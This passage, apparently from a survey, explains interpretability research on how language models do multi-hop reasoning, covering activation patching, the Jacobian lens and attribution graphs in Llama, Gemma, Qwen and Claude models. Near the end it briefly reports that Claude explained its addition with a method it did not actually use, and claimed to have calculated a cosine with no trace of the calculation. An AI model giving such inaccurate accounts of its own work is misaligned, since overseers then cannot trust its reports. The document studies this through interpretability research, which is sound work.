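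On two-hop questions, Llama 3's bridge entity was readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. On four-hop questions, the answer was readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues then looked at individual questions for which they could decode both entities.

| Hops | Questions | Answer readable before first bridge entity |
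|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

The inversion is therefore common even on two-hop questions, though it doesn't show in the average. Liu and colleagues propose that the model's early layers recall many related facts, including possible answers, at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The usual order would then be only the most likely of several routes.

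However, Patchscopes can produce common names from early layers by accident, which can distort a search for the first layer where a name appears. After strict filtering, the inversion remained in Llama 3's four-hop averages but shrank to less than one layer. In GPT-J, the averages showed no inversion relative to the first bridge entity, even with four hops.

An answer that can be read from a model's activations may also have little influence on its output. Liu and colleagues copied activations from runs with a noisy subject into clean runs and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3, which had the clearest inversion. The decoding results are a good reason to doubt a strict sequence of hops, but the patches suggest that Llama 3, the stronger model, still relied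 mostly on information from the subject.

### A mismatch between layers

Experiments on the small transformers trained on invented facts explain failed second hops more precisely. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported patching experiments on these eight-layer networks, which had learned each fact but could not use held-back facts as second hops. They took the representation of a bridge entity from one fact and inserted it at layer 5 of a two-hop question that reached the same entity from a different fact. If the representation stands for the entity itself, the answer should stay the same.

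Early in training, these swaps usually failed. They began to succeed around the time the networks started answering new two-hop questions, which suggests that the networks had learned a shared representation for each entity. Replacing that representation with noise made the answers worse, so the networks were using it.

The problem lay in the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations at layer 5 to those at the last layer. The map worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions. This fits their explanation that, for held-back facts, the upper layers had learned only to pass on finished answers.

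Two remedies support this diagnosis. Training the upper layers further on single facts, with internal representations as input instead of words, substantially improved accuracy on the questions the network had failed. Sharing weights between the bottom and top layers raised the similarity between the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 and its ordinary form at layer 1 from about zero to 0.81. Networks trained from scratch with shared weights correctly answered 62 to 79 percent of natural-language questions with a held-back second fact.

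Zhao and colleagues found a related division in a pretrained model. They patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Large on 100 two-hop questions and measured how much each patch restored the bridge entity and the final answer. Heads that mainly restored the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly restored the answer, though many heads restored both.

Researchers used such circuits to edit facts. After editing with ROME, a standard method, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact 61.5 percent of the time when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5 percent of the multi-hop questions that depended on it. Fine-tuning only the parts in a circuit found with EAP-IG raised multi-hop accuracy to 49 percent, compared with 26 percent for similar fine-tuning of the whole model.

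### A circuit for a logic puzzle

The facts needed for an answer can also be in the prompt, which makes the steps easier to change. *A Implies B* (2024) studies puzzles with two rules and three facts. In one example, A or B implies C, and D implies E. A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C. The model has to write a short proof, which should start with A because A makes C true. To choose this first word, it has to find the relevant rule, then the relevant facts, and then decide between them.

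The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. To find the circuit, they changed only the question, from C to E, so that the proof should start with D. They then copied the activations of single attention heads between the two runs and measured which heads moved the answer from A towards D.

In Gemma 2 9B, activation patching identified 13 of the model's 672 attention heads as important. These heads form four groups. The first group works at the position of the letter in the question. One of its heads puts more than 85 percent of its attention on the conclusion of the relevant rule, which links the question to that rule. Heads in the second group move this information to the final position, where the model writes its answer. At that position, a third group attends to the relevant facts, and a fourth picks out the letter that should start the proof.

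The researchers checked these roles with more specific changes. Reversing the order of the two rules does not change the answer but should mislead a head that locates a rule. As expected, the heads in the first group had the largest effects when they patched the signals that mark where each rule is. Swapping the truth values of the facts had the largest effect on the heads that process facts.

To test whether the 13 heads were sufficient, the researchers let them run normally but gave all other heads their activations from the run with the changed question. They then measured the difference in score between the two letters relative to the normal difference, so 1 means the usual preference for the right letter and −1 means an equally strong preference for the other.

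| Heads that ran normally | Share of normal difference |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except those that locate the rule | −0.97 |
| All except those that move the information | −0.40 |
| All except those that process facts | 0.17 |
| All except those that decide | −1.11 |

This is a stronger result than finding a few important heads, because it shows that the 13 heads together carry nearly all the information about which question the model is answering, and that each group is necessary. But the other heads and the MLP layers still did whatever work the two prompts have in common, such as recognising the format. The analysis relies mainly on where the heads attend and doesn't specify how they represent a rule or a truth value. It also covers only the first word of the proof, in models that got 70 to 86 percent of the puzzles right.

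All three models had the same four groups of heads, but Gemma 2 27B also had heads that respond to "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads affected the output directly. Three-layer networks trained only on these puzzles instead mixed the steps together and began working out the answer earlier. A full explanation of a small network may therefore be a poor guide to how a large pretrained model does the same task.

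### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some models do more than one forward pass before answering, without writing out their steps. They produce a series of vectors and feed each one back in as input in place of a word. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (February 2026) tests whether each vector holds one reasoning step. It uses CODI, a training method in which a model learns to answer after a fixed number of vectors by imitating its own activations from runs with written steps.

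The task multiplies a running total by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 7 and 4, the total starts at 6, becomes 43 and then becomes 23, the remainder when 43 × 4 + 1 = 173 is divided by 50. The main model had three layers and used six vectors.

On this two-step version, the intermediate total was readable from all six vectors, so the model had not given each vector a separate step. The researchers then changed the second input and tried to restore the right answer by patching in activations from a correct run. Patching the marker just before the vectors worked every time. Patching the first vector worked about 80 percent of the time and the second about 70 percent, while patching later ones never worked. The total was still readable in those later vectors, but the earlier ones had probably already passed the wrong value to the answer.

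The model handled the last input differently. When the researchers changed that input, no patch to the vectors helped, but a patch at the answer position restored full accuracy. The model therefore used the vectors for the intermediate total and combined that total with the last input only at the end.

With four or more steps, the model stopped keeping a full record. Only the last one or two totals were readable, even in a 31-step version, and increasing the number of vectors to as many as 20 didn't reliably add more. The researchers think this is because the arithmetic makes much of the earlier history irrelevant. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. About 59 percent of the possible inputs share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses information in this way. When the researchers divided by the prime number 41 instead,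 no step lost information, but accuracy fell sharply and even the last total was no longer readable in the vectors.

On longer problems, this small model never represents most of the steps separately. Its vectors are therefore not a hidden version of a written chain of thought with one step in each vector, and an overseer who decoded them one by one would miss those steps.

### Parts that compensate for one another

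Patching a single part can fail to reveal its role because other parts do the same job or react to the change. Yang and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues' work on this self-repair, known as the hydra effect. A researcher who doesn't allow for it could remove a head that normally supplies "Texas", see the model still answer "Austin", and wrongly conclude that the head was irrelevant.

One remedy is to hold the later parts at their original activations so that they can't react. If removing a head lowers the score for "Austin" by 3 points under this restriction but by only 1 point without it, the later parts made up for the other 2 points. The sufficiency test for the logic circuit similarly fixed the activations of all the other heads, although the MLP layers could still react.

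Another remedy is to patch several parts at once. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, compared runs of Qwen 2.5 0.5B on arithmetic word problems. In the clean runs the model wrote out its working, and in the corrupted runs it answered directly. Copying one attention head's output from a clean run into a corrupted run made no meaningful difference, but copying the outputs of a selected set of heads moved the answer towards that of the clean run.

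Random activations had no such effect, so the result didn't come just from disturbing more heads. Activations from a different problem did help, though less. They can't have contained the right intermediate numbers, so part of the effect must come from something more general, such as how the model sets out an answer. Dura and colleagues also found that removing the selected heads disrupted the model's ability to write numbers and to separate the example from the actual problem. Patching several parts together can overcome compensation, but makes it harder to tell which part performs which step.

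### Patches that create a new path

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers often copy only one direction of an activation, such as the one they think represents the state, and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a path that is normally dormant.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for both states, but a negative value would make the model more likely to answer "Sacramento". The model normally computes the answer elsewhere. The activation is (1, 0) in the Dallas run and (−1, 0) in the Oakland run.

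A researcher now copies only the diagonal direction, which combines the two coordinates equally, from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. The patch subtracts 1 from both coordinates and gives (0, −1). The model outputs "Sacramento" because the second coordinate is now negative. The patch caused this by moving information from a coordinate that has no effect on the output into one that the model wasn't using, so the result doesn't show that the researcher found the model's representation of the state.

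The danger is greatest when a program searches for a direction that makes the swaps succeed, because it can find such combinations automatically. Makelov and colleagues call for more evidence that the model uses the direction, though they don't reject the method. In this example, patching each coordinate separately would expose the problem. Changing the first has no effect because the rest of the model doesn't use it, and changing the second only replaces 0 with 0. Copying the whole activation has no effect either, so it is a warning sign when patching a direction changes the answer more than patching the full activation does.

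## Reading and changing unspoken steps with the Jacobian lens

Researchers can reduce the risk of creating a new path by choosing their directions before they run any swaps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which derives one direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. They developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on three of the company's commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (from smallest to largest).

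### One direction for every word

Where the logit lens assumes that all layers represent a word in the same direction, the J-lens measures how a direction at one layer translates into directions at the last. Let h_ℓ(t) be the residual vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and let h_final(t′) be the one at the last layer and position t′. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) lists how fast each entry of the final vector changes when each entry of the earlier vector changes slightly. The J-lens uses its average:

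J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) over many prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards

Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. They included later positions because a model may compute something at one word and output it several words later. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. If pushing an activation in some direction makes "ant" more likely in one passage and less likely by the same amount in another, the two effects cancel. This leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word when its activations point in a given direction.

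To read an activation h_ℓ, the lens replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

readout = softmax(W_U × N(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and N is the same rescaling as in the logit lens. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. A high rank means that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce the token at some point, though not necessarily next. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is called that token's J-lens vector.

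On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens found the step more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and larger on arithmetic and poetry. The tuned lens tended to skip to the answer because it is trained to predict the model's output. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" 38 percent of the way through the network, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

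### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another inside the model. Let v_s be the J-lens vector of the concept they want to remove and v_t that of its replacement. The matrix V has these two vectors as its columns. The swap is:

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V†h

The two numbers in c are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best reproduce the activation h. V†, the pseudoinverse of V, calculates these amounts, and σ swaps them. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

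Suppose that activations have three entries, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two overlap, as vectors for related words often do. The activation (5.6, 0.8, 2) contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", plus a third entry that neither vector affects. Its dot product with the "ant" vector is 4 rather than 1 because of the overlap with "spider", so the method calculates both amounts together. Swapping the amounts gives 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the new activation is (4, 4, 2).

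The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readouts of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Swaps also changed what the model planned to write. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model normally completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which suggests that the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

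### The intermediate results of a sum

The spider question has only one hidden step. The prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" better tests whether the lens can follow a chain. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49, and the intermediate results are 21 and 42. None of the three numbers ranked highly in the first third of the network. They then rose together until about 71 percent of the way through, where 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers.

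Gurnee and colleagues checked this order with patches that don't use the lens. To change 21 to another value, they averaged activations over many prompts in which the first result had that value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer only around the depth where 21 had reached first place in the readouts. The same was true of 42 and 49 at their own depths, so the lens gives the right timing for this sum at least.

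They then used swaps in Sonnet 4.5 to see what the model does with each result. The lens also showed the word "doubled", so they included it. Each of these swaps made the predicted answer the model's top choice:

| Swap | Remaining calculation | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Replacing 21 with 63 gave a different answer from replacing 42 with 63. If the swaps had merely pushed the model towards numbers associated with 63, both should have had the same effect. The model therefore uses 21 as a number it still has to double, and 42 as a number to which it only has to add 7.

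Swapping 4 or 17, however, had essentially no effect. The number 21 is already computed when it appears in the readouts, and the addition that produces it happens in a form the lens doesn't show. Swapping the final 7 had a partial effect: it raised the probability of the answer the swap should have produced, but 49 remained the most likely. The lens recovers intermediate results well, but only some of the operations.

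Models can also calculate while writing about something else. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the readouts went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. In a larger set of trials, the result of the calculation appeared near the top of the readouts 95 percent of the time. The rate fell to 72 percent when the model also had to keep an unrelated concept, such as citrus fruits, in mind.

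### How often the swaps work

To go beyond selected examples, Gurnee and colleagues ran swaps on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each original concept with a random one from the same category. The predicted answer became the model's first choice in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These success rates are high because an accidental change would rarely produce exactly the predicted answer. The failures are harder to interpret because the model may have taken a shortcut or the lens may have identified the wrong direction for the concept.

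A successful swap could also be misleading if the vector for "spider" happened to contain some of the vector for "8". The swap would then change the answer directly, without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. In that case, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, which supports the view that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

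Another experiment tested how much of a concept's representation lies in these directions. For 90 two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for the hidden concept, such as China, without using the lens. They averaged the activations over other prompts that implied the same concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split this vector into the best approximation they could form by adding positive amounts of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. They call the set of all activations that a few J-lens vectors can form in this way the J-space. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

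| What the swap exchanged | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The small part tied to words was more than twice as effective as the much larger remainder. Even the remainder's 28 percent success rate seems to depend mostly on the J-space, because later layers can use the remainder to work out the new concept and write it back there. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the success rate fell to 6 percent. That figure may understate what the remainder can do, because holding those amounts fixed also kept the original concept in place, where it could still push the model towards the old answer.

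If the model represents a country in one place and many parts of the network read it from there, the same swap should work for different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and in one such example it did. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer only 76 times. Doubling the amounts subtracted and added raised this to 101.

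Success varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none of 48. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the readouts. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in directions that don't match the vectors for the number words. Swaps of numbers can sometimes work, as those of 21 and 42 did in the longer sum.

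### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Models also use information without relying on these directions. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one on the tokens of the question that followed. The model then answered French when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected an inserted French sentence.

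The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for all of these tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, suggests that the model has at least two routes for the same fact, one for ordinary language processing and another that makes the fact available for answering questions about it.

In another test, the lens missed information the model was using. To continue a text whose lines all have about the same width, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Sonnet 4.5 did this well on 11 passages, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. A swap that replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked directly about the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46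 to 65. Numbers appeared even when the model had to give only the first letter of the count, and the swap changed that letter from F to S.

A step's absence from the readouts is weak evidence that the model skipped it. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-space matters when a model has to pass a result to whatever operation the prompt calls for, and that well-practised operations can bypass it. They can't yet predict which tasks will bypass it. This is a problem for overseers, since training could turn a step that the lens once showed into a routine that no longer appears.

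### Removing the strongest directions

The researchers also tried to suppress the J-space as a whole. At every token position in a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the intervention would impair its reasoning and not its ability to state the answer. Sonnet 4.5 had answered almost all of the 50 two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers used the widest band. The same intervention had much less effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

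The effects varied widely across 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 remained about as good as before at multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding an answer in a given passage. It became clearly worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at two-hop questions, analogies, translation and decoding a simple cipher. On school mathematics problems, it did much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This fits the idea that written steps store intermediate results the model would otherwise hold internally.

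The ablation is good evidence that two-hop reasoning needs the J-space, but its effects weren't limited to reasoning. Performance also fell on trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. The tasks the model could still do mostly involve choosing between options or copying from a passage, while those it did worse on mostly involve producing something new. Some of the losses may therefore reflect the kind of answer required rather than the number of steps.

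### What the lens leaves out

Like the other lenses, the J-lens can name only single tokens, so on a question with the intermediate step "photosynthesis", it could show only "phot". A variant called the template lens avoids this by starting from whole words. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a given word, and the researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages and compare them with those for other words. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German.

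On questions with intermediate steps of up to four tokens, the J-lens became much less reliable as the steps got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. But the template lens requires someone to choose the words in advance, and it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens tends to do.

Even a correct readout is only a list of words, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the network, most readouts are noise, which could mean that those layers contain no unspoken steps or that the lens can't read them.

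The J-space part of the activations also never accounts for more than a tenth of their total variance. Most of what the model computes lies outside the J-space, although the experiment with the 90 questions shows that variance doesn't measure importance. The lens can show which results the model makes available to its later layers, but not how it reached them.

### Outside assessments and open models

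Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the work and published their responses (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Several of them discuss the paper's comparison with a theory of human consciousness, but the evidence about reasoning doesn't depend on that comparison.

Neel Nanda, one of the commentators, leads research on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study of modular addition. He finds the evidence for a kind of working memory in these models compelling, especially the swaps in multi-step questions. He says the J-lens reveals a model's variables but not its algorithms. He expects it to miss important steps and give many false alarms, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses to test with other methods.

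Nanda offers two hypotheses for why the middle layers represent concepts in directions tied to words. Nanda's best guess is that many later computations can use the same concept, and some of them simply output its word. The other hypothesis is that the link to words is a by-product of training. Many parts of a network have to use the same direction for "basketball", and almost any direction would do. But if training tends to push them even slightly towards the direction for outputting the word, these pushes add up over many prompts, while pushes in other directions cancel out. Under either hypothesis, the J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. An imprecise vector can still be good enough for reading a concept, but its errors matter more when researchers use it to add or remove the concept.

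Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for some of the successful swaps, that the directions for France and Paris might both contain a general "Frenchness". Swapping France for China would then turn Paris into Beijing without any second lookup. The difference in timing in Sonnet 4.5 counts against this explanation. When Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the results were less clear. Swapping the intermediate concept in two-hop questions had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda thinks their questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris.

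| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| English concepts behind non-English text | replicated |
| Corrected form of a misspelled word | replicated |
| Keeping a concept in mind while copying | moderate success |
| Two-hop questions | swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes | failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | failed |

Nanda points out that the failures may be due to mistakes in the setup or to the weaker model. But the experiments that did not replicate cleanly include the three most directly relevant to multi-step reasoning, so the strongest evidence for intermediate steps in the J-space comes from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

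*J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and fitting it to 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. The failure may reflect GPT-2 more than the method, since Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a J-space.

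Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean". Nanda's team also found that these phrases appeared in the readouts when a sentence was ambiguous. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the joke. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the directions for these phrases, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. In this case, the lens may show a procedure that the model is about to carry out, and not only a result. The evidence is preliminary, because the team picked the prompts by hand and simply removing the directions had little effect.

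### Clearer readouts in early layers

Later versions of the lens address the noise in the early layers. *R-lens* (2026) attributes much of it to errors that build up as the gradient passes back through many layers. To reduce these errors, it treats some parts of the calculation as constants, such as the factor that rescales each activation. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, whereas the J-lens first showed it in layer 14.

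The early layers of these models thus contain concepts that the J-lens misses. That doesn't mean the model has already taken the first step of the question by layer 2, because sushi and Japan are closely associated in any context. But the post also reports ablations on 30 two-hop questions in several open models. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from all layers reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did. This is evidence that open models use such concepts too, although the directions may also contain part of the answer. The R-lens's advantage in reading concepts was greatest in the largest model and absent in the smallest ones.

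In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It includes this improvement and also changes how the lens averages. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. A filter then removes tokens that keep appearing without good reason.

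The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it in place of J_ℓ in the same formulas. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present the work as preliminary. A better average should reduce the number of steps the lens misses because of noise, but it can't by itself reveal steps that have no one-word name.

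## Tracing one answer with attribution graphs

A lens may show "Texas" in a model's middle layers, but not which earlier activations produced it or how it led to "Austin". An attribution graph diagrams these links for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes how to build one, and Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in a second paper. Anthropic published both in March 2025.

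### Readable parts in place of neurons

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, researchers train a second network to find cleaner features to use as nodes. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. Each number is the activation of one feature, and each active feature adds its own fixed direction to the reconstruction. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from only a few features. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

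A sparse autoencoder describes what activations contain, but not how the model computes them. The features it finds before an MLP layer affect those it finds after the layer through the layer's neurons, and a neuron's response to one feature depends on which others are present. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published comparisons disagree about whether sparse autoencoders or transcoders are more accurate for a given number of active features.

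Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) × a(ℓ′)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

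Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders merged them into features in layer 1. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other in turn, which the shorter graph doesn't show. If the original model works that way too, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

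### A replacement model for one prompt

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half the cases. Small errors at each layer add up, so the replacement model is too inaccurate to use as an account of the original.

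To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention scores and the factors that rescale its residual vectors, and hold these fixed. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the account is right. A better test is how much the error terms contribute to the output.

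With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of a source s to a later feature t is:

contribution = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a Dallas feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, a "state" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.2 to the Texas feature, and an error term contributes 0.3. The Texas feature then receives 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.2, and the graph has an arrow for each of the three contributions.

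The nodes of the full graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This usually leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".

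### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98 percent on the Dallas prompt. In the graph, Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, features for the word "state" activate a group of features about Texas in general. Features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the score of "Austin", partly through a further group of "say Austin" features. The graph also has an arrow from Dallas straight to "say Austin", which is the shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route.

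The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original Haiku. Setting the Dallas group to minus twice its normal activation switched off the Texas group. The model's top answers became "Albany" (34 percent) and "Sacramento" (33 percent), which are still state capitals but of the wrong states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model produced words that were not capitals.

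They also took feature groups from similar prompts about other places and activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. Strength in the table is a multiple of the group's normal activation.

| Group that replaced Texas | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
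| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

Such specific answers are strong evidence that Haiku identifies the state in a separate step on this prompt. They don't show how much the shortcut contributes, because the researchers pushed the Texas features well below zero, which may have cancelled the shortcut's support for "Austin". Places that are not US states needed an intervention four times as strong, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that these places fit the circuit less naturally.

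The choice of settings also favours success, because the researchers typically tried changes at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They did fix their feature groups before measuring any effects, which guards against picking the groups that happen to work.

The graphs also revealed planned rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit" in the carrot couplet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used with Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the next line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

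### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a more exact check. The researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly which ones activated each feature. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes. One combines the rough sizes "about 36" and "about 60" to give a sum near 92. In the other, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums that end in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

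The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in an addition table. The network needs an intermediate step like this because it can't get from separate digits to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so each of the two numbers contributes separately. A feature that directly detected sums of 5 would need positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But its total input over those two problems equals its total over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because 1 and 2 still come first and 3 and 4 still come second. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore also give positive input, although their sums are 4 and 6.

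Suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing those for the last digit of 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The account therefore has the right general structure, but it doesn't predict the result of every intervention.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer showed the same kinds of features as before, with the rough and exact routes running side by side, so an overseer who relied on Haiku's explanation would have the wrong algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text but learned to add by a different process.

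The working a model writes before its answer can also differ from its computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the study found no sign of the calculation. The second result is weaker because a graph can miss steps that took place.

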